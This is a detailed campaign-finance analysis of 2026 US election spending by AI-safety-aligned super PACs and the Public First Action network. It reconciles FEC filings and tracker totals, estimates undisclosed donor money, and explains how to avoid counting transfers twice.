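On 22 October 2026, Citation Needed's page on the Public First network listed the network's three super PACs as having raised $12.9 million and spent $23.3 million, with no cash left. Taken literally, these figures mean the super PACs spent $10.4 million more than they raised.

Filings can show a super PAC network spending more than it has raised because spending and donations are reported on different schedules. If a super PAC runs an ad on 20 June, it should report the ad to the FEC by the next day, but it may not report the gift that paid for it until 15 July. A committee must also report an ad once it runs, even if it hasn't yet paid the bill. On 9 July, Citation Needed put the network's fundraising at $9.2 million and its spending at $20.8 million. The second-quarter reports, which came out the following week, showed that Public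 First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), had given Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million during the quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The second- and third-quarter reports were both due by October, so timing doesn't explain the October figures. The page still listed Jobs and Democracy's total receipts as $2.9 million, less than a third of what Public First Action had given it in the second quarter alone. The latest Public First Action gift listed was dated 16 April. The site had apparently failed to load some of the later reports, and it probably displayed a negative balance as zero.

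Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* has fuller receipts, up to 30 September. The table combines its pages on the three committees.

| | Jobs and Democracy | Defending Our Values | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | $20.74 million | $8.41 million | $4.91 million |
| Part of that from the Public First super PAC | $4.05 million | $300,000 | None |
| Total payments | $20.07 million | $7.77 million | $4.43 million |
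| Cash left | $670,390 | $632,871 | $478,562 |

Excluding transfers between them, the committees had raised about $29.7 million and still had almost $1.8 million in the bank, although the website made them appear overdrawn.

The figures here are from 1 and 2 December, just before the 3 December deadline for post-election reports. Transformer's receipts still stopped at the end of September, so gifts and transfers from October and November are missing. The totals for independent expenditures are more current because they come from 24- and 48-hour reports.

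### What each committee spent in 2026

Jobs and Democracy had reported $18.49 million of independent expenditures by 1 December. It spent $15.03 million of this supporting Alex Bores in New York and $1.62 million, the next largest amount, supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. It also supported Poindexter ($570,204), Colin Allred ($399,676) and Bob Brooks ($263,250), and spent $599,445 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado.

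Defending Our Values, the Republican arm, spread its money more evenly. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* lists $7.88 million across ten candidates. Carlos De La Cruz of Texas received the most support, $1.49 million, followed by Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah with $998,739. In Florida's 25th district, the committee spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer and $740,265 opposing another Republican, Daniel Franzese.

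Transformer's tracker shows no independent expenditures by the third committee, Public First, which collects donations and passes them on. The tracker's page for Public First lists only one transfer to Jobs and Democracy, of $2 million in June, but its page for Jobs and Democracy lists $4.05 million from Public First. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because Public First paid out $4.43 million and bought no ads.

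The network's election spending comes to $26.4 million. Total payments would be a worse measure, even after subtracting transfers, because they include overhead and probably some ad money that vendors later refunded. Jobs and Democracy's ten largest donors account for about $19.7 million of its $20.74 million in receipts. The tenth-largest gave only $1,000, so smaller donors are unlikely to account for the other $1 million. Vendor refunds, which committees record as receipts, are a more likely explanation.

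The committee has told the FEC about one such refund. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026) answers questions that an FEC analyst raised about its pre-primary report. It describes three problems that anyone adding up filings should know about:

- The FEC had questioned the timing of some 48-hour reports. The committee didn't dispute this and said it had tightened its procedures, so a total taken shortly before a primary may be too low.
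- Another group donated production work for an ad supporting Bob Brooks. The 24-hour report included its value, but the FEC's filing software left it off Schedule E in the periodic report, so the two records disagree.
- Bryson Gillette refunded a digital ad purchase in full. The committee changed the amount on its 24-hour report to zero, but the software kept the original amount on Schedule E. Adding up Schedule E would therefore count an ad purchase that the vendor had refunded.

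The second problem makes Schedule E too low, and the third makes it too high. The letter doesn't give the amounts. The donated work may have been worth as little as $13,500, the total the tracker lists from the committee Stronger Together PA.

Records for the other committees are thinner. Guardrails Alliance began July with nearly $400,000 in cash, according to Axios. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the group would spend $1.2 million on its first general-election ads, targeting two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and a Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the group had spent $612,000 in a fourth race, against the Republican Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Its total spending is therefore between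 $612,000, if it ran none of the ads planned in October, and about $1.8 million, if it ran them all.

White also found that You Can Push Back spent $977,000 supporting Manny Rutinel in a Democratic primary in Colorado. That is a minimum for the group's total election spending, because it may have spent money in other races.

This report has no separate spending figures for Dream NYC or Tomorrow Together. AI super PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores, and $15 million of that came from Jobs and Democracy. If Dream NYC spent only on that race, as its name suggests, it spent at most about $4 million.

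Subtracting the Public First network from Gage's $44.4 million for AI safety and populist super PACs leaves $18 million for everyone else.

| Committee | Scope | Independent expenditures, 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | Middle | $18.49 million | Filings to 1 December |
| Defending Our Values | Middle | $7.88 million | Filings to 1 December |
| Public First | Middle | $0 | Filings to 2 December |
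| Dream NYC | Middle | $0–4 million | Inferred from the Bores race |
| Guardrails Alliance | Broad | $0.6–1.8 million | One confirmed race, three planned |
| You Can Push Back | Broad | At least $977,000 | One race |
| Tomorrow Together and all others | Broad | $11–16 million | Remainder of Gage's total |

The last row is the least reliable because it may include more spending by You Can Push Back, as well as spending by groups that don't appear in the table. A researcher could determine how much of the row's spending belongs to Tomorrow Together from the group's own filings, which take a few minutes to get from the FEC's website.

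White's list also includes Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. One of its ads promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". On that evidence, the group isn't seeking stricter AI rules, so its spending doesn't count as AI safety spending.

Spending on this scale was new. In 2024, the closest equivalent was ARI's political action committee, which raised about $92,000, and none of the super PACs in the table is known to have been active. The Public First network can have done very little in 2025 either, because the earliest Public First Action gift that Citation Needed lists is $50,000, dated 24 December.

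### New York's 12th district

Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores by 19 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Jobs and Democracy responded with $450,000 to support him.

Both sides kept spending through the spring. Most of the individual purchases in Transformer's early April list of recent filings were ordinary in size. Jobs and Democracy reported spending $20,500, $167,116 and $73,046 in support of Bores within four days. Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, had reported four purchases against Bores in March, ranging from $50,000 to $256,692.

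Jobs and Democracy PAC reported at least 70% of its spending on the race in the final two weeks. A report it filed on 10 June, 13 days before the vote, put its running total at $3.9 million, and its final total was $13.2 million or $15.0 million, depending on the tracker. Late reports might exaggerate this surge, but other records also show money arriving quickly.

Between 8 and 11 June, four Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million to the Public First super PAC. On 12 June, the super PAC transferred $2 million to Jobs and Democracy. The transfer may have included older money, but the timing suggests that most of it came from the employees' gifts.

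Voters couldn't have learned this before the primary, because the pre-primary report covered receipts only up to 3 June and the next report wasn't due until 15 July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given Public First $1 million earlier, on 4 May, but that gift also stayed out of the news until Baeza Garcia (2026) reported it on 16 July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

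| Who spent | On which side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | For Bores | $13.2–15.0 million |
| Other AI super PACs | For Bores | About $4 million |
| Leading the Future's network | Against Bores | More than $8.1 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

The two figures for Jobs and Democracy come from Citation Needed and Transformer. The sites agree on the other Public First candidates they both name, so their methods seem similar. The gap could come from one site missing a late report or the other still counting a refunded ad. Transformer's $15.0 million is the better central estimate because it is more recent and Stan also put the network's spending at about $15 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks is consistent with the lower figure.

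WYSU (2026), a public radio station, published an even higher total of more than $29 million from AI and tech groups on both sides. The amounts in the table, excluding Bloomberg's, add up to about $27 million. Other tech groups may account for the difference.

Bores finished second to Lasher, another state assemblyman. Bores faced $8 million of attacks and had at least $15 million of support, but Lasher also had help from outside the AI industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher was the favourite and that a $10 million contribution from Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, supported him. Nearly all of that must have gone to an outside group, because the law caps gifts to campaigns. With Bloomberg's money included, about $18 million went to opposing Bores or supporting Lasher, and up to $19 million went to supporting Bores.

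The vote wasn't a clear rejection of AI regulation either, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. An estimate of spending doesn't depend on what the money achieved, so the full $15 million counts in the middle scope even though Bores lost.

### The named donors

Transformer's three committee pages list the people who gave to the super PACs. The table adds up each person's gifts across the network and includes everyone who gave at least $75,000 by 30 September.

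| Donor | Employer on the filing | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 |
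| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |

With smaller gifts included, named people gave about $4.3 million, 78% of it from Anthropic employees. Leike gave $400,000 to Public First and $100,000 to each of the other two committees. Someone who looked only at Jobs and Democracy, which ran the Bores ads, would find less than $250,000 from individuals and miss the gifts from Amodei and Lofgren.

Public First Action supplied far more, about $24.3 million. The data records it under several names, such as "Public First Action" and "Public First Action Inc", which the trackers list as separate donors, so a researcher has to add their totals together. FEC records identify the original donor for only about 15% of the network's money.

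### Gifts to candidates

A person can also give directly to a campaign, but only up to $3,500 per election. To match what Jobs and Democracy spent, about 4,300 people would have had to give Bores the maximum for the primary.

According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, its software recognises common variations of a company's name, such as "Anthropic PBC" for "Anthropic", when matching donors by employer. But this method can miss people who have left an AI company. For example, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave $10,000 to Jobs and Democracy and is listed under "Clear-Eyed AI".

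Donations to ARI's committee, ARI PAC, show how many donors a search by employer can miss. Unlike a super PAC, ARI PAC can give money to candidates and can accept no more than $5,000 a year from each person. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers three weeks in May and June and lists four gifts of $5,000. One donor worked at Anthropic, one at Adobe and one at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The fourth was a self-employed trader, so a search limited to the leading AI companies would find only the Anthropic employee.

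Pending refunds and inconsistent names can cause smaller counting errors. The gift brought the trader's total for the year to $10,000, twice the limit, and ARI PAC marked it as "refund in process". Until the refund goes through, the committee's receipts are $5,000 too high. The trader also seems to be listed as a donor to Defending Our Values, with the first and last names reversed, so a search for the exact name would find only one of the gifts.

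Other errors come from intermediaries. Many donors give to campaigns through a platform such as ActBlue, which processes donations for Democrats. Suppose someone gives Bores $3,500 this way:

1. ActBlue reports receiving $3,500 from the donor, earmarked for Bores.
2. ActBlue reports passing $3,500 on to the Bores campaign.
3. The campaign reports a $3,500 gift from the donor and notes that it came through ActBlue.

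When someone donates to a candidate through ActBlue, a search for the donor's name returns two records of the same gift, one from ActBlue and one from the campaign. Counting both doubles the gift. Keeping only ActBlue's record can hide the candidate's name, since it may list ActBlue as the recipient. Transformer's software traces each earmarked gift to its final recipient. Someone working by hand can avoid both problems by counting only the campaign's record.

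ARI PAC's staff choose which candidates receive its money, so it isn't an intermediary in this sense. From January to 3 June 2026, it raised $163,343, gave $107,000 to candidates and other committees, and spent $2,277 on running costs. It gave to members of both parties, including $1,000 each to Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Representative Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat. The $107,000 belongs in the narrow scope and should replace the donors' gifts to ARI PAC in the count, because adding both would count the same money twice.

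This report has no reliable total for gifts that individuals made directly to candidates because of AI safety. The total is probably small compared with the super PACs' spending because the law caps such gifts, though several hundred committed donors giving to many candidates could add a few million dollars.

### The results in November

AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, who cites White's tracker. The Public First network had mixed results:

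| Candidate | Network's position | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | For | $15.03 million | Lost the primary |
| Valerie Foushee | For | $1.62 million | Won the primary |
| Rhett Marques | For | $959,908 | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Gabe Evans | Against | $599,445 | Evans lost in November |
| Pete Ricketts | For | $262,625 | Won the primary and in November |

Bores accounts for 57% of the network's spending, so the share of its money that backed losers depends mainly on one race. Marques, an Alabama Republican, is harder to classify as a winner or loser. The network spent on his primary, which he won, but he then lost the general election in a district redrawn to favour Republicans.

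The November results are not good evidence of whether the ads worked. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, called the election a "sweeping win for Democrats". In such a year, many Republicans would have lost whether or not an AI group spent against them. The safety side welcomed Rutinel's victory over Evans and Buckhout's loss to Representative Don Davis in North Carolina, but both races followed the national trend. To isolate the effect of the money, a researcher would have to compare these races with similar ones that had no AI spending, and there are too few races to do that.

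The primaries came before the national swing, but they are hard to interpret for other reasons, such as Bloomberg's support for Lasher. Win rates don't help much either. White found that Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI super PACs also avoided close contests in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

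## Estimating money from undisclosed donors

FEC filings show that about $24.3 million of the Public First network's money came from Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at its centre, but not who gave that money to the group. Public records show even less about the group's spending outside elections. Until its tax returns are available, anyone estimating how much came from undisclosed donors, or how much the group spent outside elections, has to start with what the group and Anthropic have announced and subtract what public records show.

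### What Public First Action has said about its finances

According to the online encyclopedia entry *Public First Action*, the group planned to raise between $50 million and $75 million and had already raised nearly $50 million. The entry mentions Anthropic's February gift but not its July one, so the figure dates from between the two. It is probably from early in that period, because by mid-April Brad Carson was putting the group's cash alone at more than $50 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

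| Date | Amount | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | $50–75 million | Fundraising goal | *Public First Action* |
| Early 2026, after 12 February | Nearly $50 million | Money raised | *Public First Action* |
| Mid-April 2026 | More than $50 million | Cash in hand | Carson, in Axios |
| 30 June 2026 | More than $80 million | Money raised | The group, in Axios |
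| By the election, 3 November 2026 | More than $63 million | Money spent | A claim with no public filing behind it yet |

These figures differ because they measure different things at different times. The June total included $20 million from the previous ten days, during which Alex Bores lost his primary. The organisers told Axios that the surge reflected a backlash against the industry's super PACs.

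The $63 million is the least reliable figure in the table. It could cover Public First Action alone or the whole network, and it could include bills the group hadn't yet paid.

Fundraising totals also need caution because they can include promises. Leading the Future offers a comparison because its super PACs must report what they actually receive. In April, it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios. Citation Needed lists $75.8 million for the group's three super PACs. Some of the difference may have gone to an affiliated nonprofit, but some was probably money donors had only pledged. Greg Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, according to Curi.

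Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, cites FEC filings for a higher figure of $125 million in receipts for Leading the Future. That figure is hard to reconcile with the other reported amounts. Koltai also reports that the main super PAC had paid out about $52 million, and Gage found that the network ended the cycle with more than $20 million unspent. Together, those amounts come to a little over $72 million, close to Citation Needed's total.

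Public First Action's $80 million could also include pledges. Carson's April figure counts only cash in the bank. If the group had more than $50 million after passing $5.5 million to its super PACs, it had received at least $55.5 million by then. But the April figure also comes from the group, and nobody outside it has published a bank statement or an audit.

### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic announced its first $20 million on 12 February 2026. The company described the money as support for public education about AI, safeguards and American leadership, and didn't mention any restriction on using it in elections. Reuters reported that day that Anthropic would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates" who favoured regulation. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*, reported that Public First Action planned to back 30 to 50 candidates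 from both parties in state and federal races and had started buying ads the same day.

On 17 April, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company was paying for the campaign, which had been the natural conclusion. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic had restricted the gift from "being used to influence federal elections".

Anthropic announced another $20 million on 21 July and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The April statement had covered only federal elections. Anthropic may have widened the terms, but it seems more likely that the spokesperson in April mentioned only the part that concerned Congress. The July announcement describes the purpose for which Anthropic "made" both gifts and doesn't mention a change.

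The difference matters for state races such as Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. If the terms covered only federal elections, Anthropic's money could have paid for the ads praising her. Under the July wording, it could have only if Public First Action treated those ads as education on an issue. Anthropic has published its description of the terms but not the grant agreements, so outsiders can't tell how the group decided what counted as issue education.

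Later accounts also put the total at $40 million, one by Koltai the day before the election and one by Gage three days after it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, discusses political activity as a business risk. According to the passage, which Lansing quotes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026), Anthropic has taken part in politics "through contributions, advocacy, or support of political organizations" and will probably continue to do so. The passage names no recipient and gives no amount, so the two announcements remain the best evidence for the $40 million.

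The restriction may not have held back the group's election work at all, although Transformer's April article warned that candidates who favour AI safety might be "even more outgunned than expected" without Anthropic's money. If Carson's cash figure was right, at least $30 million of the group's balance that month came from other donors, which is more than Public First Action gave its super PACs by the end of September.

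Anthropic's money may even have made the election work easier. If it covered policy staff and public education, the group could save other donors' gifts for campaigning. A 501(c)(4) may not make campaigning its primary activity, so $40 million for other work also lets it campaign more without breaking that rule. A restriction on one donor's money therefore doesn't necessarily limit what the group does overall.

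Two descriptions of the gifts need correcting before anyone uses them in an estimate:

- Citation Needed describes the Public First network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. The company's $40 million is 40% of the $100 million that the group would have raised by late July if the July gift came on top of the June total. Anthropic is probably the largest donor, but the claimed totals suggest that other people gave at least half of the money.
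- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, as part of an effort to elect sympathetic candidates. Anthropic's terms rule out that use of its $40 million. The $180 million is a total for political giving, not for election spending.

### How much the undisclosed donors gave

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

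Undisclosed receipts = money raised − gifts from named donors

The total raised and the known donations subtracted from it have to cover the same organisations up to the same date. At the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. That leaves at least $60 million from donors the group hasn't named. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, and subtracting that from the June total as well would give $40 million, which is too low by a third.

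The result also depends on whether the group's $80 million includes the super PACs' receipts. If it does, the total contains gifts from people named in FEC filings, who had given about $4.3 million by the end of September. The undisclosed amount would then fall to about $56 million.

A less likely but more serious possibility is that the group had already counted Anthropic's July gift in its June fundraising. The group said it had raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and Anthropic announced a gift of exactly that size three weeks later. Axios's source denied that Anthropic had donated more, but that could still be true if Anthropic had only promised the money. If the group did count the gift early, only about $36 million would have come from undisclosed donors.

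| Starting point | Undisclosed receipts | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to super PACs in FEC filings, to 30 September | At least $24.3 million | The group kept to Anthropic's terms |
| Cash in mid-April plus earlier transfers, less Anthropic's first gift | At least $35.5 million | Carson's cash figure was right |
| June total, less Anthropic's first gift | At least $60 million | The total was right and covered only the 501(c)(4) |
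| The same, less named gifts to the super PACs | About $56 million | The total covered the whole network |
| The same, less Anthropic's second gift | About $36 million | The group had counted a promise from Anthropic |

The $24.3 million figure needs the fewest assumptions because the super PACs reported receiving that amount. The Democratic arm received $15.4 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). Transformer lists another $7.94 million for Defending Our Values, and the remaining $1 million went to the Public First super PAC. Anthropic, the 501(c)(4)'s only publicly named donor, barred the group from using its donation for elections. If the group followed those terms, all $24.3 million came from donors who remain anonymous.

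This minimum has grown from $5.5 million in April. But it is a poor guide to the group's full receipts, because super PAC reports don't include money that Public First Action kept or spent itself.

A range of $36 million to $60 million seems reasonable for undisclosed gifts up to 30 June, with the upper half more likely. The total could exceed $60 million, because the group said "more than" $80 million and may have kept raising money through the autumn.

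A researcher could narrow the range by asking Public First Action for its 2025 tax return, which should be complete by now if the group uses the calendar year. The return would show how much of the $80 million arrived before 2026. Its Schedule B would also show the sizes of gifts, some of which were probably large, since a group is unlikely to raise $20 million in ten days from gifts of a few thousand dollars each.

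### How much the group spent outside election records

A similar subtraction gives the spending that FEC data on election ads miss:

Spending outside election reports = claimed total spending − independent expenditures reported to the FEC

Gage counted $44.4 million of independent expenditures by all AI safety and populist super PACs as of 6 November. Subtracting that from Public First's claimed $63 million leaves $18.6 million.

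To get a number that is hard to dispute, the calculation subtracts everything that safety and populist super PACs spent on election ads, including spending by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which don't belong to the Public First network. Public First Action might have given money to super PACs outside its network, and FEC summaries wouldn't necessarily make that obvious. The subtraction therefore allows for the extreme case in which Public First Action paid for all of the ads. Even then, about $19 million of its claimed spending went elsewhere.

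A more sensible central estimate is about $37 million, which comes from subtracting only the network's own independent expenditures, $26.4 million by 1 December. If the claim covers only the 501(c)(4), subtracting the $24.3 million it transferred to the super PACs leaves about $39 million, less any transfers in October and November.

Both calculations rely on several assumptions about dates and coverage:

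- The claim runs to the election on 3 November, while Gage's count runs to 6 November. Late reports of ads from the final days could raise the FEC total, though the network's own total was still only $26.4 million four weeks later.
- The claim and the FEC figures have to start at the same time. Public First Action was founded in 2025, so its $63 million may include some spending from that year.
- Super PACs report their overhead to the FEC, but not as independent expenditures. Perhaps $1 million or $2 million of the "outside" money is therefore in FEC filings after all.
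- The group has to have used "spent" in the ordinary sense. Some campaigns announce ad reservations as spending and later cancel them.

The accuracy of the group's spending claim matters more than any of these. If the group actually spent $55 million, the minimum would fall from about $19 million to less than $11 million, and the central estimate from $37 million to less than $29 million. If it spent only $44 million, the minimum would fall to zero.

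Some evidence suggests the claim is about right. The group said it had raised $80 million by June, and Anthropic then gave more, so the group could afford to spend $63 million. The central estimate of $37 million is close to the $40 million that Anthropic gave for education and policy work. Those figures would be consistent if the group had spent most of Anthropic's money on its stated purpose and other donors' money on elections. This isn't proof, because the group could have spent undisclosed donors' money on education as well and left some of Anthropic's unspent.

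Spending outside election reports is different from spending by undisclosed donors. Anthropic is a publicly known donor, although its money doesn't appear in election reports. The FEC's records do include the $24.3 million from undisclosed donors that reached the super PACs. Undisclosed donors therefore paid for at least that much of the claimed $63 million, and for nearly all of it if the group hadn't yet spent any of Anthropic's gifts.

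Little is known about how the other $37 million was spent. Issue ads in Tennessee and Florida account for some of it. Polling, salaries, lobbying, events and grants to other nonprofits could account for the rest, though any grants would appear again in the recipients' spending. The 2026 tax return should separate these expenses, at least by type.

### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance also has both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). Curi reported in mid-October that together they had raised $11.7 million, but didn't say how much each had raised. Only the super PAC has to name its donors, so undisclosed donors could have given anything from almost nothing to nearly $11.7 million.

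This undisclosed amount is easier to estimate than Public First Action's. A researcher can take the super PAC's receipts from its FEC filings, remove any money that came from the 501(c)(4), and subtract the result from the announced total of $11.7 million. The remainder is what the 501(c)(4) raised, provided the announced total didn't count transfers between the two groups twice.

The spending calculation is less useful here because the group announced only what it had raised. Its known and planned election ads total $0.6 million to $1.8 million. Subtracting them leaves roughly $10 million to $11 million, some of which may have gone on running costs or still be in the bank. The remainder could be smaller, because the $1.8 million excludes any ads against Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom Gage lists as another of the group's targets. It is the most the group could have spent outside election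 ads, and counting it as money spent in 2026 would be a mistake.

### The dispute over secret donors

In April, Transformer criticised Public First Action for passing money from anonymous donors to super PACs. The group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue and wants AI companies to disclose more about their models. Transformer argued that voters are entitled to similar openness about who pays for campaign ads. It added that many of the super PACs' named donors have ties to AI safety research or effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. It said both communities highly value candour.

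Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He had given $500,000 to the Public First super PAC under his own name. Public First Action said its policy is not to comment on its donors.

Cohen is right that funding a super PAC through a 501(c)(4) is common. Transformer accepted that the practice is not unusual in Washington, and expected Innovation Council Action, a group that supports the Trump administration's AI agenda, to set up its own super PAC. But a common practice can still be bad for voters, so the reply doesn't answer the criticism. Cohen's own gift also shows that people could support the network's election work openly.

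A better defence might be that disclosure could harm some donors. Carson has said the donors include employees of companies whose leaders or investors fund the other side. In October, Curi reported that allies of President Trump had started a new campaign against Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism. An engineer at OpenAI could reasonably worry about appearing in a public filing. But employees of Google DeepMind and Meta gave to the super PACs under their own names, and fear of an employer is a weaker excuse for a very wealthy donor than for a junior researcher. Without the sizes of the gifts, nobody outside the group can tell which kind of donor supplied most of the money.

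Companies with federal contracts may not give to super PACs. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* had earlier suggested that they could get around the ban by giving to Public First Action. Carson and a spokesperson wouldn't promise to refuse money from Anthropic. The terms Anthropic later described would resolve this concern for its own gifts if the group kept that money separate. The concern would remain for other donors, because the public couldn't tell whether any of them were federal contractors.

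Leading the Future, on the industry's side, discloses more about the sources of its election money than the Public First network does. It is a super PAC, so it has to name the people and companies that fund it and, through it, its Democratic and Republican affiliates. Most of the Public First network's election money has no publicly named source.

Leading the Future also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, which promotes a federal framework that the industry favours. The nonprofit's money from the super PAC comes from named donors, but Transformer judged that Build American AI "almost certainly" has other, anonymous donors. Transformer considered this less serious because Build American AI isn't the network's main tool for influencing elections. That distinction is fair for a voter who wants to know who paid for an ad.

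The distinction matters less for measuring total political spending. Build American AI and Public First Action can both spend undisclosed money on issue ads and public education, and that spending would not appear in FEC filings. An estimate that adds $37 million to the safety side for work outside election records, but nothing to the industry side for Build American AI, would overstate the safety side's relative size.

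## Adding the pieces without counting a dollar twice

A dollar given for AI safety advocacy can pass through two or three organisations before anyone spends it, and each may report it. A combined total should count each dollar either where it enters the field or where someone finally spends it, but not both.

Adding up the figures reported for the Public First network would count about $49 million twice. Anthropic (2026) reported $40 million in gifts to Public First Action. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by June, and the network's three super PACs reported $34.1 million in receipts by the end of September. These figures total $154 million but represent only about $105 million in separate gifts, because the $80 million already includes Anthropic's first $20 million, and $28.7 million of the super PACs' receipts came from elsewhere in the network.

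### The formula

A researcher can count money where it enters, by adding up receipts, or where it is finally spent, by adding up outlays. Outlays are all the payments a group makes, including grants to other groups. They suit a yearly estimate better because a gift that arrives in December may pay for ads the following June.

Total spent = all groups' outlays − transfers among those groups

If Oᵢ is what group i pays out in a year and Tᵢⱼ is what it passes to group j, the total is ΣOᵢ − ΣTᵢⱼ. Subtracting the transfers removes the sender's payment to the recipient but keeps what the recipient spent. The total correctly excludes money the recipient still has at the end of the year, because nobody has spent it yet.

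Only transfers between two groups on the list should be subtracted from the total. A payment to a group outside the list stays in the total because no other entry includes that money.

### $1.04 million counted twice

In the first quarter of 2026, the Public First super PAC sent $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values, according to Axios. Public First had already reported that money as receipts from its donors, and the two affiliates reported it as receipts again. Adding up the three committees' receipts therefore counts $1.04 million twice.

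Much of the money may have moved once more before those transfers. Citation Needed lists a $1 million gift from Public First Action to the Public First super PAC on 24 February. If that gift funded the transfers, the same dollar from an anonymous donor appeared in the receipts of three organisations within a few months.

Each transfer increases the error. Public First sent Jobs and Democracy another $3.3 million in the second quarter, according to Axios. Together with the earlier $740,000, that matches the $4.05 million that Transformer lists as transfers between the two committees by the end of September. The table applies the formula to the network's super PACs up to that date.

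| To 30 September 2026 | Receipts | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.74 million | $20.07 million |
| Defending Our Values | $8.41 million | $7.77 million |
| Public First | $4.91 million | $4.43 million |
| Simple sum | $34.06 million | $32.27 million |
| Transfers among the three | −$4.35 million | −$4.35 million |
| Corrected total | $29.71 million | $27.92 million |

The corrected totals differ by $1.79 million, close to the $1.78 million in cash that the committees reported. The two figures should match because the committees had almost no money before 2026. A researcher can run the same check on any closed group of committees, and a large gap usually points to a missed transfer or a missing report.

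### A transfer that left the network

Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* describes spending that a list of AI committees would miss. Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. The fund then reported spending $1 million in support of Manny Rutinel, a Democrat running for the House in Colorado, and $1 million against his primary opponent, Shannon Bird. A spokesperson for Public First Action confirmed the gifts and said the fund had chosen which ads to run.

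The fund's Meta and Google ads were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights rather than AI, so a researcher who sorted ads by subject would leave them out. Sorting by the purpose of the group that paid for them puts the $2 million in the middle scope, along with the rest of the network's money.

To count the $2 million only once, a researcher can either count the gift as Public First Action's spending and leave Latino Victory Fund off the list, or add the fund's ads and subtract the gift. Counting both the gift and the ads would give a total of $4 million.

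### Why published totals disagree

Most of the published totals for AI election spending come from the same FEC records, but they differ in date, the committees they include and the kind of spending they count. The table lists the main ones by date. Tech Oversight's *Election 2026* (2026), a campaign group's tracker, uses the widest list of committees. The July figure from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, appeared in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

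| Source | Total spent | Whose spending | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $3.56 million | Safety side only | About 10 April |
| Tech Oversight | More than $54 million | 17 committees | 12 June |
| CNBC | At least $44 million | The two largest networks, one on each side | End of June |
| Citation Needed | $45.5 million | The same two networks | 9 July |
| OpenSecrets, in WYSU | $43.3 million | AI super PACs on both sides | 14 July |
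| Jenkins | $55.5 million | AI super PACs on both sides | Mid-August |
| Curi | $48 million | Safety groups and individual donors | 14 October |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | The two largest networks, primaries only | 29 October |
| Gage | $44.4 million | Safety and populist super PACs | 6 November |
| Gage | $72.3 million | AI super PACs on both sides | 6 November |
| White | About $80 million | AI super PACs on both sides | 13 November |

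The largest differences come from dates. Transformer's tracker showed $3.56 million for the safety side in April and $44.4 million seven months later. An article that quotes the April figure without its date would badly mislead a reader in December.

CNBC's $44 million and Gage's $44.4 million are similar only by coincidence. CNBC's figure covers both sides up to June, while Gage's covers only the safety and populist side up to November.

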